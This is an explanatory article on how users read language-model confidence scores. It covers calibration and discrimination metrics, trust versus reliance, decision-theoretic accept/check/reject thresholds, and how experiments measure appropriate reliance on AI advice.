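# Combining machine learning, cognitive science and human-computer interaction to study how people should read model confidence

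## What model confidence is and which fields study how people read it

Model confidence is an estimate of the probability that a model's answer is correct. Sometimes the model produces the estimate itself, and sometimes a separate program computes it from the model's outputs. The estimate matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their wrong answers can read as well as their right ones. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Estonia might return a polished paragraph about Tartu, although the capital is Tallinn. A user who doesn't know that can't tell from the prose whether to accept the answer, check it elsewhere or reject it. A confidence display might help the user decide. A confidence display is anything that shows the user how likely an answer is to be right, such as a percentage, a label, a phrase like "I'm not sure", a highlighted word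 or a level of alarm.

A display of model confidence can fail because the estimate is poor, or because people misread or ignore a good one. Machine learning researchers work mostly on the estimate. Cognitive scientists study how people form beliefs and weigh advice. Researchers in human factors (the study of people operating machines such as aircraft) and in human-computer interaction, or HCI, observe what users do with a system. These groups sometimes use the same terms to mean different things, so the terms need careful definition.

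### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 75% confidence to each of a large batch of answers, about three quarters of them should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025) review confidence in people and machines in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. They use the psychologists' term for discrimination, "metacognitive sensitivity", and treat it and calibration as separate facets of the same ability.

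Ten answers are enough to show the difference.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 20 points |

The model is overconfident at both levels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its size. Here, the ECE is (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15.

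The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination. Six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs (90% against 60%), the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

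Changing the model's 90% scores to 80% and its 60% scores to 40% reduces the ECE to zero. The AUC stays at 17/24 because the order of the answers has not changed. Giving all ten answers a score of 60%, the model's overall accuracy, also reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUC drops to 0.5. A display can therefore have a low calibration error and still give users no help in deciding which answers to check. Real models tend to fall somewhere in between. In the example that Steyvers and Peters plot, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reached an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

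ECE can also depend on how scores are grouped into bins, a weakness the toy set doesn't show. Real scores take many values, so whoever computes the ECE must choose the bins. If three of the five answers at 90% had been right and four of the five at 60%, the ECE would be 0.25 with a separate bin for each confidence level. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence would be 75% and accuracy 70%, so the ECE would fall to 0.05 because the overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating the uncertainty of language models and found ECE in 16 of the papers. Many of those 16 used test sets of fewer than 5,000 items. At that size, using a smoothed version of ECE can change which model looks better calibrated.

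### Trust and reliance

Much of the research uses a definition from the human factors researchers Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that a system will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of going along with what the system produced. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An employee may rely on a tool because the employer requires it, without trusting it, and a surgeon may trust a tool but still check its output because a mistake would be serious. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, discuss "reliance without trust" as a distinct case and treat trust and reliance as related but separate constructs.

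The distinction between trust and reliance determines what an experiment can record. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. The player saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. The player then either relied on the agent or chose to look the answer up later. Relying gained points if the agent was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. The researchers measured reliance because they could observe it directly, whereas trust depends on a mental state that varies.

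Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Older human factors papers use the terms misuse and disuse. Someone who accepts all ten answers in the toy set accepts four errors. Someone who accepts every answer at 90% and rejects every answer at 60% accepts only one error but also rejects two correct answers. The same person can make both mistakes, so we cannot tell from how often people follow a system whether they follow it well.

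A user can also accept a wrong answer without judging badly. The wrong answer at 90% has the same score as four right ones, and a user with no other information cannot tell it apart from them. Appropriate reliance therefore means accepting right answers and not accepting wrong ones *as far as the available evidence allows*.

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. They remark that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance.

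### What each field measures

Machine learning researchers call this work uncertainty quantification. A method assigns each answer a score, and the researcher compares the scores with a list of which answers were correct. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes this as "correctness prediction", usually measured by AUC. The tests are cheap and easy to repeat because they need no human readers, but this also means that a method can improve for years without anyone learning whether it helps users. Devic and colleagues individually annotate 37 of the papers in their review, and only two of those tested a method on people. The test questions were also often unlike those a user would ask. Of the 22 sets of questions that at least two of the papers used, 15 were multiple choice, and none involved a task in which a bad decision could do harm.

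Cognitive scientists study the mental processes behind people's judgments. They studied confidence for decades before language models existed, mainly people's confidence in their own memories and perceptions, and they have their own measures of discrimination, such as the correlation between confidence and accuracy across trials. They also model how beliefs change. *Learning to Trust* (2026), for example, describes a person's response to an AI's confidence signals with a mathematical model that has two quantities, a baseline level of trust and a sensitivity to the stated confidence, and updates both after each trial. Separating the two lets researchers distinguish a user who distrusts the system in general from one who misreads what a stated confidence of 60% means.

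Steyvers and Peters also caution against assuming that confidence is in error when it looks too high or too low. It may be the best policy given a person's goals, for instance when a confident mistake would do far more harm than a hesitant one.

Researchers in human factors and HCI record what people do when they use a system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the field's key objective as appropriate reliance rather than trust, yet in much of the experimental work participants still give one overall rating of how far they trust the system. Such a rating cannot show whether the trust is deserved, since that depends on what the system can do. Wischnewski and colleagues therefore excluded studies that did not at least define the system's ability. The studies they kept all took place in laboratories or online, and many of the laboratory studies recruited students. These studies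 are good evidence of how people behave under controlled conditions, but weaker evidence of how a nurse or an accountant behaves after using the same tool every day for a year.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

All these fields use the word "calibration", and they compare different things when they use it.

| What someone calibrates | The comparison |
|---|---|
| A model's scores | Stated confidence against the share of the model's answers that are correct |
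| A person's own confidence | How sure people are of their own answers against how often they are right |
| A person's trust in a system | How far people trust the system against what it can do |

Trust calibration is defined more loosely than ECE. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, calculates it as an estimate of the person's trust minus an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, with a warning when the difference passes a threshold that the designer sets. Other researchers compare the system's trustworthiness with the person's behaviour. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas that researchers measure in largely the same way, often by counting how many times a user goes along with the AI.

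Benk and Sokol also object that trust calibration presupposes someone who can say which outputs were correct. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. There is a correct answer to which path is shorter, but there may be none to which path the hiker should take, or none that anyone could know in advance. This objection limits where trust calibration applies more than it refutes the idea. ECE and AUC also require a list of correct answers, so all of these measures suit factual questions better than open-ended advice.

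People easily confuse one meaning with another, most often by assuming that users will rely appropriately on a calibrated model. In the relabelled toy set, with scores of 80% and 40%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the scores and accepts everything still accepts four errors. Zhou and colleagues found that players relied less on a moderately confident phrase from an agent that usually sounded certain than on the same phrase from one that usually sounded unsure. A test that scored only the wording would have missed this difference.

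Better decisions by people also don't show that a model's confidence scores are better estimates. A 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), found that people made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. The inflated scores were worse estimates, but they helped those readers in those tasks, perhaps because the readers gave the advice too little weight to begin with. People can also learn to read a miscalibrated model well. The participants in *Learning to Trust* learned through repeated experience to correct for an AI's confidence signals, though the calibration of the signals did not improve.

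Some users do not read confidence as a probability. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer. But a model can assign 95% confidence to an unverified answer. Improving the model's calibration would not correct this misunderstanding.

### How the literatures met

The oldest research in this area studied machines that monitored, warned and steered. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the subject back to the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users sometimes followed plainly wrong advice, and to worries later that decade about nuclear power plant safety. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how operators might adjust their trust in decision aids. The phrase "trust calibration" had reached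 computer science by 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke presented an experiment at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Information about the system helped their participants judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Parasuraman and Riley's paper on the use, misuse and disuse of automation followed in 1997. Lee and See's 2004 account of trust mainly concerned autopilots and other costly systems used at work.

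Around 2020, researchers began asking similar questions about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories and can attach a score to each decision. Yin and colleagues (2019) tested how a model's accuracy affected people's trust in it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people a confidence score beside each prediction and tested whether it helped them tell when to trust the model. Both papers appeared at computer science conferences and are among the ten most cited experimental articles in the collection that Benk and colleagues assembled.

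That collection is the best citation evidence on how the fields relate. It holds 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI, and the 36,306 works they cite. About 58% of the articles came from technology-focused fields, and only 3% from human factors and ergonomics. Yet most of the works they cite most often come from human factors, and a quarter of the articles cite Lee and See. Benk and colleagues mapped which journals and conferences authors tend to cite together and found three main clusters: human factors; management and economics; and computer science, which includes CHI. A few famous papers, including Lee and See's, link the clusters of articles. So the newer fields borrowed their theory of trust from a much smaller and older one, but kept citing mostly work from their own fields. The map stops at 2023 and leaves out studies that measured reliance but not trust.

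For language models, the main evidence is a review by Devic and colleagues, who describe a "striking disconnect" between uncertainty quantification and research on how people work with AI. They are arguing for a change of direction, and they took their papers from two existing surveys of technical methods, where user studies are unlikely to appear. Still, the stated purpose of the papers they reviewed was to help users decide, and only two of the 37 included user studies, which is very few.

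Some machine learning researchers have begun to include human participants in their studies. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from a small language model and its confidence scores. The participants responded to the scores, but the paper calls the study preliminary and leaves the effect of calibration to later work.

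Other projects start with a mixed team. At the University of California, Irvine, Mark Steyvers and other cognitive scientists worked with computer scientists to measure what they call the calibration gap, the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. UC Irvine (2025) announced the results, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The trivia game came from researchers at Stanford, the University of Southern California, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come from psychology and cognitive science. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, their paper, draws on three bodies of work and describes each separately: the psychology of persuasion, HCI studies of algorithmic advice, and recent experiments on persuasion by language models. Participants came to rely more on accurate assistants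 than on inaccurate ones only when they learned the right answer after each conversation.

The work now appears in psychology journals as well as at computing conferences, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites papers from both. Few meetings are devoted to the joint question. *CURE2026* (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-day workshop in Cyprus in March 2026 that brought together people from HCI, AI, design and psychology to discuss how interfaces should communicate uncertainty. Its organisers found that earlier workshops on uncertainty in AI had not focused on how users see and use it, and name a 2017 workshop at CHI as the closest predecessor. They received six submissions and accepted four.

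Differences in vocabulary make the research harder to find and compare. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that terms such as "reliance", "trust calibration" and "deferral" vary from field to field. Its reviewers repeated their searches as new labels turned up, but warn that they may still have missed relevant studies.

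## Deciding when an answer should be accepted, checked or rejected

Whether to accept an answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. A 90% chance of being right is ample in a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. Decision theory combines these two quantities into a rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. We can also judge how well people use a confidence display by comparing their choices with what the rule would recommend given the same information.

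### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of a check that always reveals the right one. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and checking it costs *k*. The user should therefore accept when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *k*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *k*/*L*.

If an error costs 100 and a check costs 10, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without a check is 90%. Accepting an answer at 95% costs 5 on average, which is less than the check. Accepting one at 65% costs 35 on average, which is more.

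The threshold depends on how large a loss an error would cause. It falls to 50% if the loss is 20 and rises to 99% if the loss is 1,000. Two people with different stakes can therefore both be right to treat the same answer and score differently. Neither can tell from a label such as "high confidence" whether the answer is above their own threshold. The threshold also depends on how reliable the check is. If the check catches only 80% of errors, it is worth less, and the threshold drops from 90% to 87.5%.

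A user can also reject an answer without checking it, which has a cost only if the answer was right. Suppose rejecting a correct answer costs 40. Rejecting then costs 40*p* on average, which is less than the cost of a check when *p* is below 25%. This user should reject below 25%, check between 25% and 90%, and accept above 90%. If a check cost more than about 29, it would never be worthwhile, and the user should accept above 71% and reject below that.

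The rule is older than language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces its version of the rule to Chow (1970), who worked out when a program should decline to classify a case. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and order a test in between. For language models, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that two thresholds are enough for the best policy if the scores are calibrated.

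### What a display is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are 95% likely to be right and 50 are 65% likely. On average, 20 will be wrong. Each error still costs 100 and each check costs 10.

| What the user does | Checks | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Follows a truthful display | 50 | 2.5 | 750 |
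| Follows a display that shows 95% for every answer | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |

Without a display, a user who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time should check everything and pay 1,000. The truthful display saves that user 250. A display that picked out exactly the 20 wrong answers would save 800, since the user would check only those. A user who follows the display that shows 95% for every answer pays 1,000 more than with no display.

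Both calibration and discrimination affect these totals. A calibrated display that showed 80% for every answer would save nothing. Kiyani and colleagues conclude that useful scores must often be close to 0 or 1. Suppose the display instead shows 85% for the better answers and 55% for the worse ones. It separates them as well as before, but both scores fall below 90%, so a user who takes them at face value checks everything. A user who has learned that 85% really means 95% still keeps the total at 750.

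A display is useful only if it changes what someone does. With or without it, this user should accept all 100 answers if the loss from an error is 20, and check them all if the loss is 1,000. The display helps only when the loss is between about 29 and 200. It helps most at 50, where a user without it would do equally well by accepting everything or checking everything. A designer who doesn't know how much users lose from an error can't know how much the display helps them.

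The user who follows the truthful display gets 97.5 answers right on average, while the user who checks everything gets 100. If an experiment measured only final accuracy, the display would look harmful, even though it cuts the total cost by a quarter.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this kind of comparison into a standard for experiments. Their rational decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. The benchmark is the expected payoff from choosing this way in each case, and the baseline is the expected payoff from always choosing the same party, whichever is better overall. The gap between them is the most anyone could gain over the baseline. In the example above, the corresponding gap is 250, so a user who pays 850 has captured 150 of it,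 or 60%.

Guo and colleagues propose this standard because they think the usual definition of appropriate reliance, taking the AI's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition in such cases often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they count as relying on it too much.

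### Adding what the reader already knows

The user in these examples knows nothing about the questions, but most real users know something, and their own view is also evidence. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely before any evidence. A user who is 60% sure of an answer has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a model with 80% confidence has odds of 4. If the two views rest on independent evidence, the odds multiply. When the user and model agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 86%. When they disagree, the odds that the model is right are 4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7, or 73%.

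With a threshold of 90%, this user should check in both cases. A user who is 75% sure (odds of 3) should accept when the model agrees, because the combined odds are 12, or 92%. The right response to a displayed 80% therefore depends on how sure the user already was.

The multiplication works only if, for any given true answer, the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) relies on the same assumption to combine people's labels with a model's scores. The table below shows what happens to 100 questions when the assumption fails. In both columns, the user is right 60 times and the model 80 times.

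| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 55 |
| Only the model right | 32 | 25 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 15 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 86% | 79% |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 73% | 83% |

When errors are shared, agreement should not reassure the user, because an agreed answer is slightly less likely to be right than the model's answers in general. A user who multiplies the odds anyway will put the probability that the answer is right at 86%, when it is actually 79%.

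The user's and the model's errors overlap when some questions are hard for everyone, or when both learned from the same source. They may also overlap if the user's view came from another chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

People and machines can be more independent than that. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image classifiers label distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's underlying confidence and a classifier's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and a similar figure between two classifiers. The overlap could be larger for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote.

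Independence can also disappear once one party sees the other's answer. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which a language model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. The figures come from a post hoc analysis of only 58 cases, but the difference is large. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and that hospitals, before adopting a model, count how often it and clinicians are wrong on the same cases.

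Economists call the habit of treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who count shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with an informative but weak AI than with no AI. The result is theoretical, and how often this happens depends on how much real users' knowledge overlaps with the AI's.

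In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They proved that any such rule will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same party. It can safely defer to a different party only when that party is completely certain. Doing better reliably requires either independent errors or data on how the parties' errors are related.

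### When a person and a model do better together

Complementarity means that a person and a model are strong on different cases, so together they can do better than either alone. Suppose the user can't check any of the same 100 answers but can answer the questions unaided. The user would get 70% right where the model is at 95%, and 80% right where it is at 65%. Alone, the user scores 75% and the model 80%. If the user accepts the model's answers at 95% and answers the rest unaided, the pair scores 87.5%.

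A user who gets only half of the questions right alone should accept even the answers marked 65%, because their own answers are less likely to be right. Their final score is therefore 80% with or without the display, even if its confidence figures are accurate. Even a display that identified every wrong answer would not tell the user the right one, unless there were only two options. It could still lead the user to stake less on a doubtful answer or postpone the decision. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) likewise suggests that better-calibrated trust may not improve joint decisions unless people have knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

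*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

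An earlier study shows this pattern in two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

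Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. This is a reason not to assume that a score will improve decisions by itself, but it does not prove that displaying confidence is useless. The analysis compared experiments with different tasks, people and models, and it did not separate informative scores from uninformative ones. Results also varied widely between experiments.

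Newer work on generative AI has found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and covered 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 results where experimenters had also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

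*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. In a second dataset, people received fixed advice with explanations and could not ask questions. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's, and on every question the AI got wrong they did worse than people working alone. The two datasets involved different tasks, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a confidence score beside a finished answer is more like the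 fixed advice than the conversation.

### Why calibrated scores can mislead a careful reader

Most people would trust an answer more when its confidence score is higher, but this rule can fail even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for readers who combine the score with their own confidence.

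The table below adapts an example from their proof, with numbers chosen for illustration. It sorts 60 answers by the model's score and by how confident the reader was in each answer before seeing that score. Each cell gives the share of its answers that are correct.

| Reader's own confidence | Score of 50% | Score of 60% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 10 | none | none |
| Medium | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | none |
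| High | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All answers | 15 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration. The reader's confidence is sensible too, since answers are right 30% of the time when it is low, 60% when medium and 70% when high. But when the reader is highly confident, an answer scored 60% is much less likely to be right than one scored 50%.

If the reader can't check, and wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best policy accepts the three groups that are 90% correct and rejects the other three. It gets 48 of the 60 decisions right. But a highly confident reader would have to accept answers when the model's confidence is 50%, reject them at 60% and accept them again at 90%, which readers couldn't reasonably be expected to guess. The best policy that never switches from accepting to rejecting as the reader's or the model's confidence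 rises gets 44 right.

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the reader's confidence. For a highly confident reader, the three scores in the top row would become 90%, 30% and 90%. A reader who accepted every answer scored above 50% would then get all 48 decisions right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that matters "human-alignment", which means that the chance of a positive outcome, here a correct answer, never falls when the model's confidence and the reader's both rise or stay the same. They proved that separate calibration is enough to achieve it, at least approximately. The system would have to ask readers how sure they are before showing a score, and would need plenty of past cases at each confidence level. Two readers might also see different scores for the same answer.

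The proof shows only that such cases exist, and the example is deliberately artificial. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in existing data on four tasks, including recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where the scores were best aligned with people's confidence. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

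*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw an AI's calibrated confidence that it was red, and could then change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, the share who switched to the better colour was at least 15 percentage points higher with well-aligned scores than with badly aligned ones. Recalibrating the badly aligned scores, the remedy available to a designer, raised the share of good final guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

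## Testing whether a display improves reliance

A designer should decide how to test a confidence display before choosing one, because the same display can succeed by one measure and fail by another. In the basic comparison, researchers randomly assign people to see the same model answers with or without the display, so that any difference between the groups comes from the display. They must also decide what participants do with each answer, which questions to ask and what to measure.

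### Study designs

| What participants do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how likely each answer is to be right | How well people read the display | What they would do with the answer |
| Answer with the model's help | Accuracy and acceptance in something close to normal use | Whether people would have given the same answer anyway |
| Answer, see the model's answer, then answer again | Who changed their mind, and whether they should have | How people behave when nobody makes them answer first |
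| Accept the answer or check it at a cost | Whether people check the answers that are worth checking | Whether they skip checks out of trust or to save effort |

People's probability estimates are a poor guide to their decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule converted the estimates into the predictions, and people did better on the estimates than on the predictions.

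Having participants answer with the model's help from the start is closer to ordinary use than having them answer alone first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this design partly because many real decisions do not begin with an independent human answer. But a participant who gives the model's answer may have known it already. Comparison with a group that works without the model can show how often this happens on average, but not whether a particular person already knew the answer.

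Asking people for an answer both before and after the advice solves that problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this design. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer, but giving one may also help them. In the re-arrest experiment, people who answered first came closer to the right overall level of reliance, though they were slightly worse at telling when the AI was the better guide.

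A test comes closest to the decision a display is meant to support when people can check the model's answers. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people searched images for dangerous vehicles. Participants could inspect the images themselves or leave them to an automated aid, and they earned credit for both speed and accuracy. This scoring let the researchers calculate the ideal number of images to delegate and count any excess as overtrust, although some people may have delegated more just to reduce their workload. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied the same kind of choice with 199 participants, who could verify or accept answers from chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance. A good test records all three, since people can doubt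 an answer without checking it.

### Counting accepted answers

The most useful counts are the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. In signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate measures overreliance, and 100% minus the hit rate measures underreliance. (Research on alarms usually attaches the terms to faults instead, so that a hit is a warning about a real fault.)

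Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. Users who reject an answer work out the question themselves and get it right 40% of the time, whether or not the model was right. Without a display, they accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They therefore get 72 questions right by accepting the model's answer and 4.8 of the 12 they answer themselves, for a total of 76.8.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
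|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 76.8 | 68.8 | 79.0 |
| AUC of the users' choices | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Display A reduces overreliance by 20 points, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But it makes users more suspicious of every answer, so they reject 16 more right answers than before and make 8 fewer correct decisions overall. The AUC, which here treats an accepted answer as having higher confidence than a rejected one, does not change. Display B does help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

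The two rates do not count equally. Rejecting a right answer loses 0.6 of a correct decision on average, while rejecting a wrong one gains 0.4, and there are four times as many right answers. If *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of correct decisions is

40 + 48*h* − 8*f*.

A display must therefore lower the false-alarm rate by more than six points for every point it takes off the hit rate. Display A lowers the false-alarm rate by one point and display B lowers it by 20. Even with display B, users make slightly fewer correct decisions than the 80 they would make by accepting everything.

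Researchers often report only one side of this trade-off. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Readers can then interpret the same result in opposite ways. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Raees and Papangelis list the method as improving appropriate reliance, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists it among methods that reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

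Final accuracy can be as misleading a measure as overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. People who can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, and follow half of them, will be right 50% of the time. Suppose one kind of explanation leads people to follow only 30 answers out of 100, all of them correct, and override the rest. Another leads them to follow 90 and override 10 that were correct. Both groups score 60%, but the second improved only by following the AI more often.

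When participants rate how likely each answer is to be correct, researchers can calculate ECE and AUC for those ratings just as they would for the model's scores. If the ratings have a lower AUC than the displayed scores, participants have lost information that was on the screen.

In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Wischnewski and colleagues found 16 studies that used the same established scale, while others used only a single question. Researchers most often counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people can pass this test while trusting both systems too much.

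### Measures that need a first answer

Someone who accepts a right answer may have had the same answer in mind. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the questions on which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. They define two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of questions on which people switch to the right answer, out of those that they first got wrong and the AI got right.
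- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share on which people keep the right answer, out of those that they first got right and the AI got wrong.

In the previous section's example of 100 questions with independent errors, only the model was right on 32 and only the user on 12. If the user switches to the model's answer on 24 of the 32 and keeps their own on 6 of the 12, RAIR is 75% and RSR is 50%. Including the 48 questions that both got right, the user makes 78 correct decisions. A user who always switched would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never switched would have the reverse, so neither rate means much alone.

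*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines two similar rates by dividing how often people follow helpful advice by how often they follow wrong advice. In this example the ratio is 75% ÷ 50% = 1.5. A user who followed only 10% of the helpful advice and 2% of the wrong advice would have a much better ratio of 5, but would make only 63 correct decisions. Researchers should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

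Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, saw a classifier's verdict on each, and judged again. Highlighting the words behind each verdict made people more likely to take good advice (RAIR rose from 30% to 39%), with no significant rise in how often they took bad advice (RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it). Final accuracy was 54% without highlighting and 56% with it, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown little of this effect.

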